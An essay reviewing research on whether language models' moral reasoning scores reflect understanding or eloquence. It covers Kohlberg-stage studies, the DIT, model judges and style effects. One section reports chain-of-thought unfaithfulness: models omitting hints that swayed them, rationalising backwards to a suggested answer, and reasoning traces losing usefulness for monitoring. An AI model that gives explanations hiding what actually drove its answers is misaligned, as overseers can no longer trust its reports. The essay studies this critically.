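Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues gave Rest's test to seven models in *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (2023). They used five of the original six stories and wrote four new ones that the models could not have seen in training. In one new story, a teacher called Rajesh considers hiding from his vegetarian neighbours that he eats meat at home. The researchers presented each story 48 times, with the statements and answer options in different orders, because models may choose an item because of its position in a list.

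The oldest model, GPT-3, had a P score of 29.84, while random ranking would have produced 30.56. GPT-3 often chose the statements in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, regardless of their content. GPT-4 scored 55.68, slightly above the average of 53.9 for graduate and professional students in the 1999 study by Rest's group. The other five models scored between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

The comparison with graduate students is rough, because the human average comes from the original stories, while almost half of GPT-4's score comes from stories that Tanmay and colleagues wrote and classified themselves. The models' scores varied widely between stories. On two of the nine, including the one about the escaped prisoner, no model did better than random ranking, and GPT-4 did poorly on the story about Rajesh. Tanmay and colleagues interpreted this variation as a sign of gaps in the models' understanding. They could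 only guess why GPT-4 scored so high, suggesting that its training may have included many examples of postconventional reasoning or that the ability may have emerged without them.

The DIT is a recognition task, so writing well doesn't raise a model's score. A model may still score higher because phrases like "basic rights" appeared thousands of times in approving contexts in its training data. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), models' postconventional scores fall substantially when researchers change the language or the prompt, which is consistent with models matching the form of a principled answer. But a person who took the DIT in a second language they knew poorly would probably score lower too, even though their principles hadn't changed.

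*Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education* (2023) reports a brief trial in which ChatGPT took the behavioral DIT and then explained its choices. The explanations mentioned moral duty, compassion and the preservation of life, which matched the options it had picked. They add little to the choices themselves, because ChatGPT could elaborate on the options it was given.

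### Thirteen models, nearly all at the top

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a production task with six dilemmas: Heinz, the trolley problem (whether to sacrifice one person to save several), a lifeboat, a doctor's duty to tell the truth, stolen food and a broken promise. Each model answered a plain question, then a prompt to reason step by step, then a prompt to respond as a moral philosopher. Three answers for each combination would make 702, and the researchers report more than 600. Model judges assigned each answer to one of Kohlberg's six stages.

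| Stage | Models' answers | Approximate human distribution used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | 31% | 5% |

86 percent of the models' answers were scored at stage 5 or 6. Model averages ranged from 5.00 to 6.00. Larger models scored a little higher, but size explained only about 5 percent of the variance. The choice of prompt made no statistically significant difference, although the average rose from 5.20 with the plain question to 5.61 with the moral philosopher prompt.

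The models also scored much the same on every dilemma, with averages from 5.28 for stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. Kasat and colleagues report that every model had an intraclass correlation, a measure of how consistent scores are, above .90. They think genuine reasoning would vary more with the dilemma, as people's does.

Most models made choices that broadly fitted their reasons. Three (GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B) stood out for giving high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers considered more typical of Stages 3 and 4. Stage also correlated .61 with semantic density (roughly, how much content the words carry) and .55 with syntactic complexity (how elaborate the sentences are).

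Kasat and colleagues call this pattern "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has given the models the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development that such rhetoric normally reflects in people. They present this as a hypothesis and accept that a model's answers alone cannot prove it.

### Problems with the figures

The paper's appendix implies that about 98 percent of answers are at the top two stages, rather than 86 percent. Only two models have any answers at Stage 4, about 11 percent of each model's total, and almost no answers are below that stage. The appendix figures seem to come from 18 observations per model, one for each combination of dilemma and prompt, so averaging or voting over the three answers to each combination may have hidden some of the lower ones.

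Nearly all the differences between models are between Stage 5 and Stage 6. Kohlberg eventually stopped scoring Stage 6, and without it most of these models are tied. The effects of model size and the correlations with style therefore depend largely on a distinction that he thought his dilemmas couldn't support.

No human raters checked the stages that the model judges assigned, a step Kasat and colleagues leave for future work. They offer the similar averages of three model judges (5.42, 5.47 and 5.35) as evidence of reliability. But when almost every answer gets a 5 or a 6, two judges can have the same average and still disagree about which answers should get a 6. The judges, like the models they scored, were trained with RLHF, so they may favor the kind of moral prose those models produce.

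Some of the human comparison figures have no clear source. Kasat and colleagues credit them partly to the Moral Machine, an online experiment from 2018, and partly to "the broader moral development literature". *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Moral Machine collected over 40 million judgments about whom a self-driving car should save when it can't avoid a crash. A bare choice between a boy and an elderly man has no stage, so we can't use these judgments to work out what share of adults reason at Stage 4. Still, Kohlberg's interviewers rarely heard postconventional reasoning anywhere, so better human figures would do little to close the gap with the models.

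The correlations with writing style bear most directly on articulateness, but they are the least reliable figures. The paper's appendix describes semantic density and syntactic complexity as the strongest predictors of stage in one passage, but the captions of two figures there report no significant link between stage and syntactic complexity and no reliable predictor of any kind. With 13 models, a correlation has to reach about .55 to be significant at the 5 percent level and .68 at the 1 percent level. The paper reports .61 as significant at the 1 percent level, so either the correlation wasn't calculated from 13 model averages or the reported significance is wrong.

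Kasat and colleagues also report that their measures of writing and capability together explain 68 percent of the variance in stage. A related analysis in the appendix used eight such measures. On average, eight columns of random numbers would explain about 67 percent of the variance among 13 models (8 ÷ 12), so the 68 percent may be due to chance.

Even if the .61 is right, it is smaller than the .92 correlation that Dawson found between moral stage and hierarchical complexity in people. We would expect some link of this kind in models' answers, because Kohlberg's criteria require complex arguments.

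### Would a real reasoner look different?

Kasat and colleagues treat consistency across dilemmas as a sign that the models aren't reasoning. But Kohlberg's theory predicts consistency, since it treats each person's stage as a structured whole. Tanmay and colleagues mention a test by Georg Lind that counts the consistent use of a moral value across dilemmas as competence. Researchers took both uneven scores in 2023 and even scores in 2026 to suggest that models lacked understanding, but a test of understanding should be able to produce a result in the model's favour.

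Models can also give different answers across dilemmas while scoring at the same stage. In the same study, they nearly always broke the rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise dilemmas, nearly always followed it in the doctor dilemma, and were divided over the Heinz and lifeboat dilemmas. Samway and colleagues found that models' reasons change with the problem too. They gave models 640 versions of the self-driving car dilemma and sorted the reasons into those about outcomes, such as saving the most lives, and those about duties, such as treating everyone equally. In every model, reasons about outcomes were more common when the two groups differed in size. This is sensible, because when each group has one person, there is no larger number to save. A stage score would not show this change, since both kinds of reason can appear at Stage 5.

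The intraclass correlation that Kasat and colleagues describe is also less informative than it sounds, because it excludes any effect a dilemma has on all the models alike. If every model had scored a whole stage lower on the stolen food dilemma, the correlation would have been the same. According to one caption, DeepSeek V3.1 had notably low consistency, which contradicts the claim that every model was above .90.

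Models that stay at one stage can still contradict themselves. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) turned the answers of several models, including versions of GPT, Mistral and Llama, into logical statements and found significant inconsistency even within a single school of moral philosophy. Such contradictions are better evidence that a model lacks stable principles than a constant stage is, because a person who holds a principle should not both affirm and deny the same consequence of it.

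The mismatch between reasons and choices would be the most telling result if the researchers had measured it differently. In one analysis they label breaking the rule as the principled action, but a person at any stage can oppose Heinz's theft. For example, a model's answer might be that Heinz should not steal because nobody would agree to a rule that lets desperate people empty the pharmacy before the next patient arrives. That choice follows the law, but the reason for it is arguably postconventional. Finding real incoherence would require reading the answer and checking whether its reasons support its choice. An answer would contradict itself if it ranked life above property in every case and then, without adding anything, recommended that Heinz leave the drug alone.

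To show that RLHF produces the high-stage rhetoric, Kasat and colleagues cite Qwen3-30B Coder, a model trained mainly for programming. They say it had less moral training, a sparser moral vocabulary and lower stage scores. Its vocabulary was sparser, but its average stage was 5.33, equal to DeepSeek R1 and higher than GPT-4o (5.22) and Qwen3-32B (5.00), a general-purpose model of similar size from the same developer. If anything, this suggests that the judges did not simply reward rich moral vocabulary, though a single model is weak evidence.

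The missing development also needs more careful interpretation. Kohlberg followed the same boys as they grew up, but all 13 models had finished training on adult writing before anyone tested them, and comparing small models with large ones doesn't show how any one model developed. To look for development, researchers would have to test one model at several points during its training. Even if that model skipped the early stages, that would not settle what it understands. A woman who learns chess from grandmasters' games may never make the usual beginner's mistakes in the usual order, and we would judge her by how she plays now.

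The most serious problem, which Kasat and colleagues concede, is that Kohlberg's highest stages and the goals of RLHF may be much the same. Developers train models to respect rights, consider everyone affected and avoid harm. A model would score at Stage 5 or 6 whether it had learned these principles or only the language used to express them, so a high score doesn't show which it learned.

### Human experts and a different result

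Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *EMNLP*) asked 14 models to play a teacher in 88 dilemmas, such as conflicts between confidentiality and school rules. Nine human experts voted on which of Kohlberg's three levels each answer showed. The average score can range from 1 (preconventional) to 3 (postconventional).

| Models | Average in English | Average in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.97 | 2.92 |
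| DeepSeek V3 | 2.00 | 2.93 |
| QwQ-32B | 2.00 | 2.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.99 | 2.88 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.99 | 2.84 |
| The other nine | 2.53 to 2.81 | 2.48 to 2.90 |

DeepSeek R1 was in both studies. The model judges placed it at Stages 5 and 6, while the human experts placed its English answers at about the conventional level. The difference may come from the scorers, or from the dilemmas and the role, since a teacher has good reason to mention the school's rules. Whatever the cause, models do not get postconventional scores on every moral test.

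The effect of language is hard to explain. Five models scored at least .85 higher in Chinese than in English, and none of the others' scores differed by more than .13. Jiang and colleagues attribute the increase to the cultural norms in the training data. But Qwen2.5-32B scored 2.74 in English, while the smaller and larger models in its series scored 1.99, and all three presumably learned from much the same text. Perhaps the five models answered in an unusual style in English, or the experts applied a different standard to them. A person's grasp of fairness shouldn't change by almost a whole level when they switch between two languages they speak well, so at least some of these scores reflect something other than a grasp of fairness.

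Jiang and colleagues also compared moral scores with behaviour in role-play. They told each model to play a teacher with a flaw, such as laziness or offensiveness, gave it a student's message, and had the experts judge whether its reply was harmful. With reasoning mode switched on, Qwen3-235B's English moral score rose from 2.68 to 2.81, but its rate of harmful replies also rose, from 68 to 89 percent. Across all 14 models, the published English figures give a correlation of only about .11 between moral score and harmful replies. A harmful reply partly reflects a model's ability to stay in character, so it isn't quite the same as bad conduct. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) cites two other studies in which models' stated moral positions differed from their later decisions.

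These stage studies tested models from 2025 or earlier. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) includes newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, but it measures how the form of a yes-or-no moral question affects the answer, not the stage of the reasons a model gives. One bias it measured was −.32 in Claude Opus 5 with reasoning off and .02 with reasoning at the maximum. But another bias rose from .22 to .32 in GPT-5.4 mini when reasoning was raised from none to a little.

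### Reasons that leave out the cause

Many models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that these steps often don't show how the model reached its answer. A researcher who reads them may therefore not learn whether a principle affected the answer.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models multiple-choice questions in which the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position on new questions, and accuracy fell by up to 36 percent. The models' explanations never mentioned the position, and when a model chose a wrong answer, it defended that answer in detail.

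Newer models, trained to reason at length, were somewhat better at acknowledging what influenced their answers. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues put a hint such as "the answer is C" in the prompt. The models usually chose the suggested answer, though they would often have chosen another without the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39 percent.

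Barez and colleagues also describe a case in which researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote several steps of working that ended at 4. The researchers traced the computation inside the model and found that it had worked backwards, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value led to 4. This is close to Haidt's picture of a lawyer who starts from the client's case, except that here the researchers could inspect the process that produced the argument.

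Barez and colleagues note that other researchers have warned that tests using hints, an artificial way to sway a model, can overstate the problem. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found similar behaviour in 15 leading models without planted hints. In one example, a model answered "No" to both questions in a pair and changed its arguments to justify each answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) concludes from earlier work that faithfulness, the match between the written reasoning and what drives the answer, depends on the model and the task. A result from arithmetic may therefore not hold for the Heinz dilemma.

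In an experiment closer to moral reasoning, Samway and colleagues told models either to reason first and then choose whom a car should save, or to choose first and then explain. Reasons given before the choice were more often about duties, while those given afterwards were more often about outcomes. A model classified the reasons, but unlike Kasat and colleagues, the researchers compared a sample of its classifications with human ones and found good agreement. The experiment shows that a researcher can get a different moral outlook from the same model by asking for its reasons after the choice instead of before. It doesn't show which set of reasons, if either, produced the choices.

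The problem persists in more capable models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra acknowledges that the model's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's, and calls for auditing methods that go beyond reading that reasoning.

This research means that a model's explanation of why Heinz should steal the drug is poor evidence of what led it to that advice, however well argued it is. The research doesn't show that models' moral reasons never influence their answers, and most of it concerns hints, sums and factual questions.

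### How a reason could prove that it matters

To find out whether a stated reason guides a choice, researchers have to change something and see what follows. Barez and colleagues suggest replacing a step in the model's reasoning with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, the step was irrelevant. Suppose a model writes that Heinz should steal the drug because a life matters more than the druggist's profit. The invented tests below use that answer.

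| What the researcher changes | If the reason guides the choice | If the choice came first |
|---|---|---|
| The facts: the druggist needs the last dose to save his own daughter | The model notices that a life is now at stake on both sides, and may change its advice | It still recommends theft and finds a new reason |
| The written reason: the researcher replaces it with one for respecting the druggist's property | The model advises Heinz not to steal | It recommends theft anyway |
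| Something irrelevant, such as which option comes first | The advice stays the same | The advice may change, with a new moral reason that doesn't mention the order |

The second test is the most direct. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) makes such tests stricter by designing each edit to the model's reasoning so that it should lead to one particular new answer. If the model gives that answer, the reason probably had something to do with its choice, whereas a drop in performance alone may only mean that the edit confused it.

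*RFEval* (2026) counts reasoning as faithful only if the reasoning and the answer take the same side throughout, and changing the reasoning changes either the reasoning that follows or the answer. A model that argues for saving the life and then sides with the druggist would fail the first requirement. The second is needed because a model could decide on theft, then write a consistent defence of it, and still pass the first.

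A negative result is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues describe models that make a mistake in their written working but still reach the right answer because they correct the mistake without writing the correction down. A model might similarly ignore the researcher's reason about property because it has reassessed the case and still gives priority to the wife's life. Repeating the test with many dilemmas would help, especially if the model had to apply its own principle to cases where the principle has an unwelcome implication.

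A model could pass these tests with a bad reason, for example by reliably following the principle that Heinz should do whatever the richest person in town prefers. It could also fail them and still choose well, as Huckleberry Finn did when he protected Jim while believing that he ought to turn him in. But a moral stage score comes entirely from the reasons a model gives, so anyone who wanted to credit a model with that kind of tacit understanding would have to look at what it does.

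## How can a test keep eloquence apart from moral quality?

Someone has to read an answer to score it, so it matters whether readers can tell a good moral reason from a well-written one. Since 2024, several research groups have asked people to compare moral explanations written by humans and by language models, mainly to learn how people regard moral advice from a machine. The studies are also relevant to eloquence because the models usually write more polished answers than the people do.

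### Readers who preferred the machine

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages. Each passage explained why an act, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, was or wasn't wrong. A student in an introductory philosophy course had written one passage in each pair, and GPT-4 had written the other. The raters didn't know this, and only seven guessed that a machine was involved.

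On average, the raters chose GPT-4's passage as the more intelligent in about three more pairs than they chose the student's. They also agreed with it more often and thought its author more virtuous, though the gap in virtue was only about one pair in ten. They saw no difference in compassion. Polished prose could produce this pattern, since it makes a writer seem clever more readily than kind, but better reasons could also produce it.

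Aharoni and colleagues controlled for some differences in style. They chose the best passages from 68 students, corrected the grammar of both sources and deleted phrases like "in my opinion". They also told GPT-4 to stay under 600 characters, but its passages averaged 405 characters to the students' 324. They didn't match the vocabulary. In the robbery pair, the student says that the man "hurt an innocent man", while GPT-4 mentions the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the ratings to style. Aharoni and colleagues had conceded that style and content may be hard to separate, because readers infer a writer's meaning from word choice.

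*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026; preprint, *The Moral Turing Test*, 2024) compared how people rated models' moral answers before and after a change in style. Thirty people and two models from the GPT-3.5 family gave a verdict and a justification for each of 60 scenarios. Other people then rated the answers. They agreed more with the models than with the people in "personal" dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to save five others. The researchers then had GPT-3.5 shorten the older model's answers and add typing errors, until the answers no longer differed significantly from the human ones in length or number of typos. A new group of raters showed no preference for the models in personal dilemmas.

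That result is weak evidence that the raters had been rewarding style, because there was little preference to remove. The rewritten answers came from the older of the two models, and the raters' preference for its original answers hadn't been significant. Only the newer model had a clear advantage, and nobody rewrote its answers. Among the original answers, raters also didn't agree more with longer ones than with shorter ones. The paper suggests in one place that linguistic quality affects how acceptable people find a moral judgment, and in another that length and typos have no detectable effect.

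The raters may also have been responding to the verdicts. Garcia and colleagues averaged each rater's agreement with the verdict and with the justification. In personal dilemmas, the newer model approved of harming someone less often than the human participants did, and raters tended to reject justifications based on weighing up lives. The model may have done well simply because it rejected harm more often.

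The best-known comparison, *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025), compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and thought GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's. Their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

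Appiah is articulate too, so if GPT-4o won on style, its advantage was the orderly, considerate style that people reward when they train a model. Appiah was writing for newspaper readers, who may enjoy a digression or a joke at the questioner's expense. Their answers differed in both style and substance, so we can't tell from the ratings which one decided the result.

### When a model does the scoring

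Researchers who need thousands of scores increasingly use a model judge, a language model that scores answers written by people or other models. Chiu and colleagues (2025) checked one against human experts for *MoReBench*, a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas for testing models. People trained in moral philosophy wrote and weighted at least 20 criteria for each dilemma, such as whether an answer mentions a particular person's interests. The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion.

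Two experts independently graded answers to 100 of the dilemmas and largely agreed. The researchers then compared several model judges with the experts. GPT-5 on a high reasoning setting did best, scoring about 77 on a measure where 100 is a perfect match. GPT-oss-120b scored about 76 and cost $1.91 to run, compared with $156.12 for GPT-5, so the researchers used the cheaper model.

A score of 76 allows for many mistakes. If the judge sometimes credits a fluent answer that only hints at a consideration, and sometimes misses a consideration in a clumsy answer, the mistakes will favour articulate writers, and an overall measure of agreement won't show this.

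Chiu and colleagues did worry about length. They note that on similar benchmarks, wordier models tend to score higher because a longer answer has more opportunities to meet a criterion. They therefore publish a second score:

length-corrected score = ordinary score × 1,000 ÷ average length in characters

Suppose one model's answers average 2,000 characters and score 60, while another's average 500 characters and score 40. Dividing each score by length in thousands of characters gives the first model 30 points and the second 80. Under this formula, an answer twice as long must be twice as good to earn the same corrected score. But the most important considerations usually come early, so a fifth one has less to add. Comparing answers of similar length would be fairer than dividing scores by length.

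Extra length may also sway a judge even when it adds no new content. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists, reworded each list and added it to the answer a second time. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude preferred the padded answer about 91 percent of the time, and GPT-4 about 9 percent of the time. These answers weren't about morality, and all three judges are now old, but anyone could run a similar check on a current judge with answers about the Heinz dilemma.

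Computers were already scoring human interviews in 2004, when Theo Dawson and Mark Wilson described a program that uses a text's vocabulary to score its hierarchical complexity. Its scores were within a third of an order of the human ratings more than 80 percent of the time. The program can't follow an argument, but it succeeds because people who make complex arguments usually use abstract words. Someone who used those words without making a complex argument would probably score too high.

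As with Kohlberg's human scorers, close agreement doesn't show whether a judge is responding to the reasoning or the wording. To find out, researchers need answers that are well reasoned but badly written, or the reverse.

### One reason, written twice

A researcher can make test answers by writing both sound and unsound reasons, each in a plain and an ornate version. Here are four invented answers about Heinz, with invented average ratings.

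| | Plain | Ornate |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reason | "He should take it. She dies without it, and the druggist only loses money." Average: 4 | "The theft is warranted, for without the drug she perishes, whereas the druggist forfeits mere money." Average: 5 |
| Unsound reason | "He should take it. The druggist charges too much, so anyone can help himself to his stuff." Average: 2 | "The theft is warranted, for the druggist's exorbitant price extinguishes his claim to all his possessions." Average: 3 |

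Ornate wording raises the average rating by one point, from 4 to 5 when the reason is sound and from 2 to 3 when it isn't. A sound reason raises it by two points in either style. Style sways these raters, but substance matters more to them, and they rate the plain sound answer above the ornate unsound one.

Whether a point gained through style matters depends on who is taking the test. If five applicants for a hospital ethics committee all give equally sound reasons, style decides who comes first. The same style effect would do no harm in a group whose members all wrote alike but gave reasons of widely varying quality.

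In the table, style adds the same amount to both kinds of reason. If the amounts differed, statisticians would call this an interaction. The rows below show three possible results.

| | Sound, plain | Sound, ornate | Unsound, plain | Unsound, ornate | What style adds to sound reasons, minus what it adds to unsound ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Style helps unsound reasons more | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 | −1 |
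| Style helps only sound reasons | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 | +1 |

The negative interaction is the worrying one because it suggests that ornate wording hides flaws. Raters marked down the plain claim about the druggist's possessions but accepted the same claim in legal-sounding language. A positive interaction is harder to interpret. The better wording might help readers follow a good argument, which is not a problem, but the researcher might also have improved the argument itself while rewriting it.

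A ceiling on the rating scale can also distort the result. If ratings stop at 5 and a plainly written answer with sound reasons already scores close to that, ornate style can raise its rating only slightly. Style will then seem to help unsound reasons more, even if it affects both equally.

The hard part is rewriting an answer in a different style without changing the reason it gives. The ornate speaker in the earlier example said that the right to life takes precedence over property claims, which is more general than saying that the druggist only loses money. Kohlberg's scorers are supposed to give credit for generality, so the researcher can't treat those two answers as the same reason in different words. One safeguard is to have philosophers who don't know the purpose of the study write down the premises and conclusion of each version. If the two lists differ, the researcher has to discard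 the pair. The researcher should also keep both versions to about the same length and test the effect of padding separately.

A test needs more than one sound and one unsound reason, because results from a single pair could reflect something peculiar to the druggist example. It could use 20 sound and 20 unsound reasons, each written in plain and eloquent versions, with each rater reading all 40 reasons but only one version of each. Trained interview scorers, members of the public and a model judge could all rate the same set. Anyone who publishes a model judge could then report how much style changes its ratings, as well as how closely it agrees with experts.

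The style effect could be negative. In 2006 the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer found that readers rated authors as less intelligent when he replaced simple words in their texts with needlessly long ones. Someone who says "perishes" about Heinz's wife may just sound pompous. Fluent prose in ordinary words would probably score higher, so it would be worth adding a third version of each answer written that way.

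Researchers have tried the two halves of this design separately. Garcia and colleagues changed the style of their answers but not the quality of the reasons. For *MoReBench*, Chiu and colleagues instead asked experts to write low-, medium- and high-quality reasoning about 30 dilemmas, at around 500 words each. Scores differed significantly between the levels, and length can't easily explain the difference. But an expert who sets out to reason badly may also write badly, so the low scores could partly reflect the prose.

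### Measuring the talker, or editing the talk

The design above tests the scorer. Other remedies change the task or how researchers use the results. The first, which Sanders and colleagues recommend, is to measure verbal ability alongside moral reasoning. But a vocabulary test doesn't measure fluency, and adjusting for its results brings back the problem of over-control.

A test could control for eloquence by also having each person explain a decision that isn't moral. The interviewer could ask whether a shop should move to a bigger site and press for reasons with the same kind of follow-up questions, and scorers could rate how clearly the person explains them. Someone who explains the shop decision well but the Heinz dilemma badly probably lacks something other than verbal skill. However, adjusting for the shop ratings would remove some of what the test is meant to measure if explaining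 the shop decision and thinking clearly about Heinz draw on the same skill in organising ideas.

Requiring less language helps people who understand more than they can say. Rest's DIT and Gibbs's short written form both do this in part. Illustrations can reduce the need for language further, and Aharoni and colleagues suggest collecting nonverbal moral responses like these to avoid the influence of style. A drawing could show whether a child thinks hitting is wrong, but it is hard to see how one could show that Heinz should steal for a stranger too.

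A researcher can also keep the task the same and edit the answers. An editor would rewrite every transcript in short, plain sentences before the scorers see it, so that nobody gains from using a word like "precedence" or loses by stammering. But even a good editor will find it hard not to repair the argument too, by supplying a missing "because" or dropping a remark that contradicts the rest. Comparing the versions of two editors who worked separately would show how often this happens. Editing also doesn't help with an answer like "It's still a life", which stays just as short and ambiguous.

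### Rating the other side's arguments

The German psychologist Georg Lind designed his Moral Competence Test to measure whether people can recognise a good argument for a conclusion they reject. In one of its two stories, workers break into their company's offices to look for evidence that managers have been eavesdropping on staff. In the other, a doctor ends the life of a dying patient who has asked for it. For each story, people rate six arguments in favour of what was done and six against, from −4 to +4. Each set of six has one argument from each of Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning.

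The score, called C, is the share of the variation in a person's ratings that goes with the stage of the arguments:

C = 100 × variation between stages ÷ total variation

The three people below are invented. Their ratings appear in order from the Stage 1 argument to the Stage 6 argument, and each person rates both stories the same way.

| Person | Arguments in favour | Arguments against | C |
|---|---|---|---|
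| Rates by stage | −2, −1, −1, 1, 1, 2 | −2, −1, −1, 1, 1, 2 | 100 |
| Rates by side | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | −2, −2, −2, −2, −2, −2 | 0 |
| Does both | 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 4 | −4, −3, −3, −1, −1, 0 | 33 |

For the third person, the squared differences between stages add up to 24 in each story, out of a total of 72, so C is 33. She can tell better arguments from worse on both sides, but she likes her own side's worst argument as much as the other side's best.

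A test can ask people to rate arguments for and against their own verdict. They don't have to compose an answer, which is also true of the Defining Issues Test (DIT). But this format avoids a problem with the DIT, because people get no credit for approving of everything that supports their verdict. To earn credit, a partisan would have to admit that the other side has a point.

Reading skill and the sound of the arguments still matter, though. If the Stage 5 and 6 statements use grander language, a person who rates statements by their grandeur will get a high C without weighing any of them. The DIT includes meaningless items to check for this, but Lind's design has no equivalent. C also doesn't depend on the direction of preference, so someone who consistently prefers the crudest arguments on both sides gets 100 too. A researcher has to look at which stages the person preferred before calling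 the score competence.

*Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* applied Lind's test to ChatGPT. A high C would be weaker evidence of moral competence in ChatGPT than in a person, because ChatGPT's training data contains many descriptions of Kohlberg's stages. It could have learned from them how to sort the arguments by stage, as a student could by studying for an exam.

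Lind's idea can also apply to the scorer. *MoReBench* had experts write high-quality reasoning for both possible conclusions to the same dilemma, and the average scores for the two sets, .53 and .55, did not differ significantly. The criteria don't seem to favour one verdict over the other, which most moral tests can't show about their own criteria.

### Did they notice what mattered?

A scorer who only has to decide whether an answer mentions a particular fact has less reason to care how well the answer is worded. "She's scared of him" and "the power imbalance compromises her consent" can both earn the point. This approach also tests whether people notice the facts that matter, which Kohlberg's dilemmas don't test, since the Heinz story gives the interviewee all of those facts.

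In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on evaluating models' ethical competence and thought existing tests often missed the abilities that matter in real use. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) built a test that scores five of these abilities: whether a model identifies the morally relevant features of a situation, how it weighs them, what reasons it draws from them, whether it reaches a coherent judgment, and whether it notices that it needs more information. With standard stories, models generally did better than people without expertise. When the researchers buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people.

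The models presumably wrote just as fluently about the second set of stories. A test that separates fluent writing from noticing what is at stake should produce a reversal like this.

Scoring answers against a checklist of considerations has its own bias, because it rewards listing everything. Over a third of the *MoReBench* criteria concern identifying considerations, and fewer than one in ten carry a negative weight, so an answer loses little by mentioning irrelevant ones. Asking for the three most important considerations and penalizing irrelevant ones would make it harder to score well by listing everything.

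Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that *MoReBench* underrates models. They asked models to write the list of criteria for a dilemma, as the philosophers had done, and then checked how much of the philosophers' list each model covered.

| Model | Philosophers' points covered when listing criteria | Score for an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
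| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |

Every model covered far more considerations when asked for a list than when answering an open question. Zhu and Lazar conclude that models can identify the relevant considerations but that an open question doesn't elicit them all. Rest made a similar complaint about Kohlberg's interview, though the models lose points because they omit considerations, not because they lack the words to express them.

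The small models' results make the conclusion look too generous. Llama 3.1 8B is small and dated, yet it covered more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either such moral knowledge is very easy to acquire, or the listing task doesn't separate strong models from weak ones. The judge also graded the lists more loosely, checking only whether the underlying point appeared. Zhu and Lazar accept that listing considerations differs from organising them into a reasonable answer, and the small models fell behind at the organising.

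Their more useful finding is that the wording of the criteria affects scores. They judged that 44 percent of the human-written criteria broke *MoReBench*'s own rule about generality. Rewriting those criteria raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average, although the models' answers hadn't changed. Low scores can therefore mislead as easily as high ones. RIET Lab, a research group, similarly traced much of twelve models' poor performance on its own moral reasoning test to the output format and the framing of the task.

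Zhu and Lazar also report that considerations raised by models but missing from the human lists outnumbered the reverse by 2.26 to 1. GPT-5.4 helped decide which considerations were missing, and its own lists had the highest ratio, 4.44, compared with 2.88 for the runner-up. A second method had to agree before a consideration counted, which limits the risk of bias, but a judge from another developer would have been better.

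### Changing the case

Eloquence helps least when someone has to apply their reasons to a new case. Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, with colleagues from several universities, published a roadmap in *Nature* in 2026 that proposes centring tests of models on applying reasons to new cases, though it does not report results. Co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, told the UAB Reporter (2026) that a model "can perform well but not understand", and that researchers lack tests for the kind of moral expertise others have claimed for models.

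The roadmap calls for questions that can't have appeared in a model's training data, and for many versions of each. Some changes should affect the verdict. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but usually fine if it keeps a surprise party secret. Other changes, such as moving the lie from Monday to Tuesday, should make no difference. Researchers should also vary the format, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the open-ended and multiple-choice versions of the same question.

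A Stanford lecture, Moore and Gottlieb's *Moral evaluations*, gives an example of such a pair. A couple want a child, but the husband is infertile and his father agrees to help. In one version, the father insists on having sex with the wife and asks her to keep it from her husband. In the other, the father donates sperm through a licensed clinic, with everyone's knowledge and consent. A model that reacts to the words "his father" and "his wife" might condemn both as incest and write a dignified paragraph about family bonds each time.

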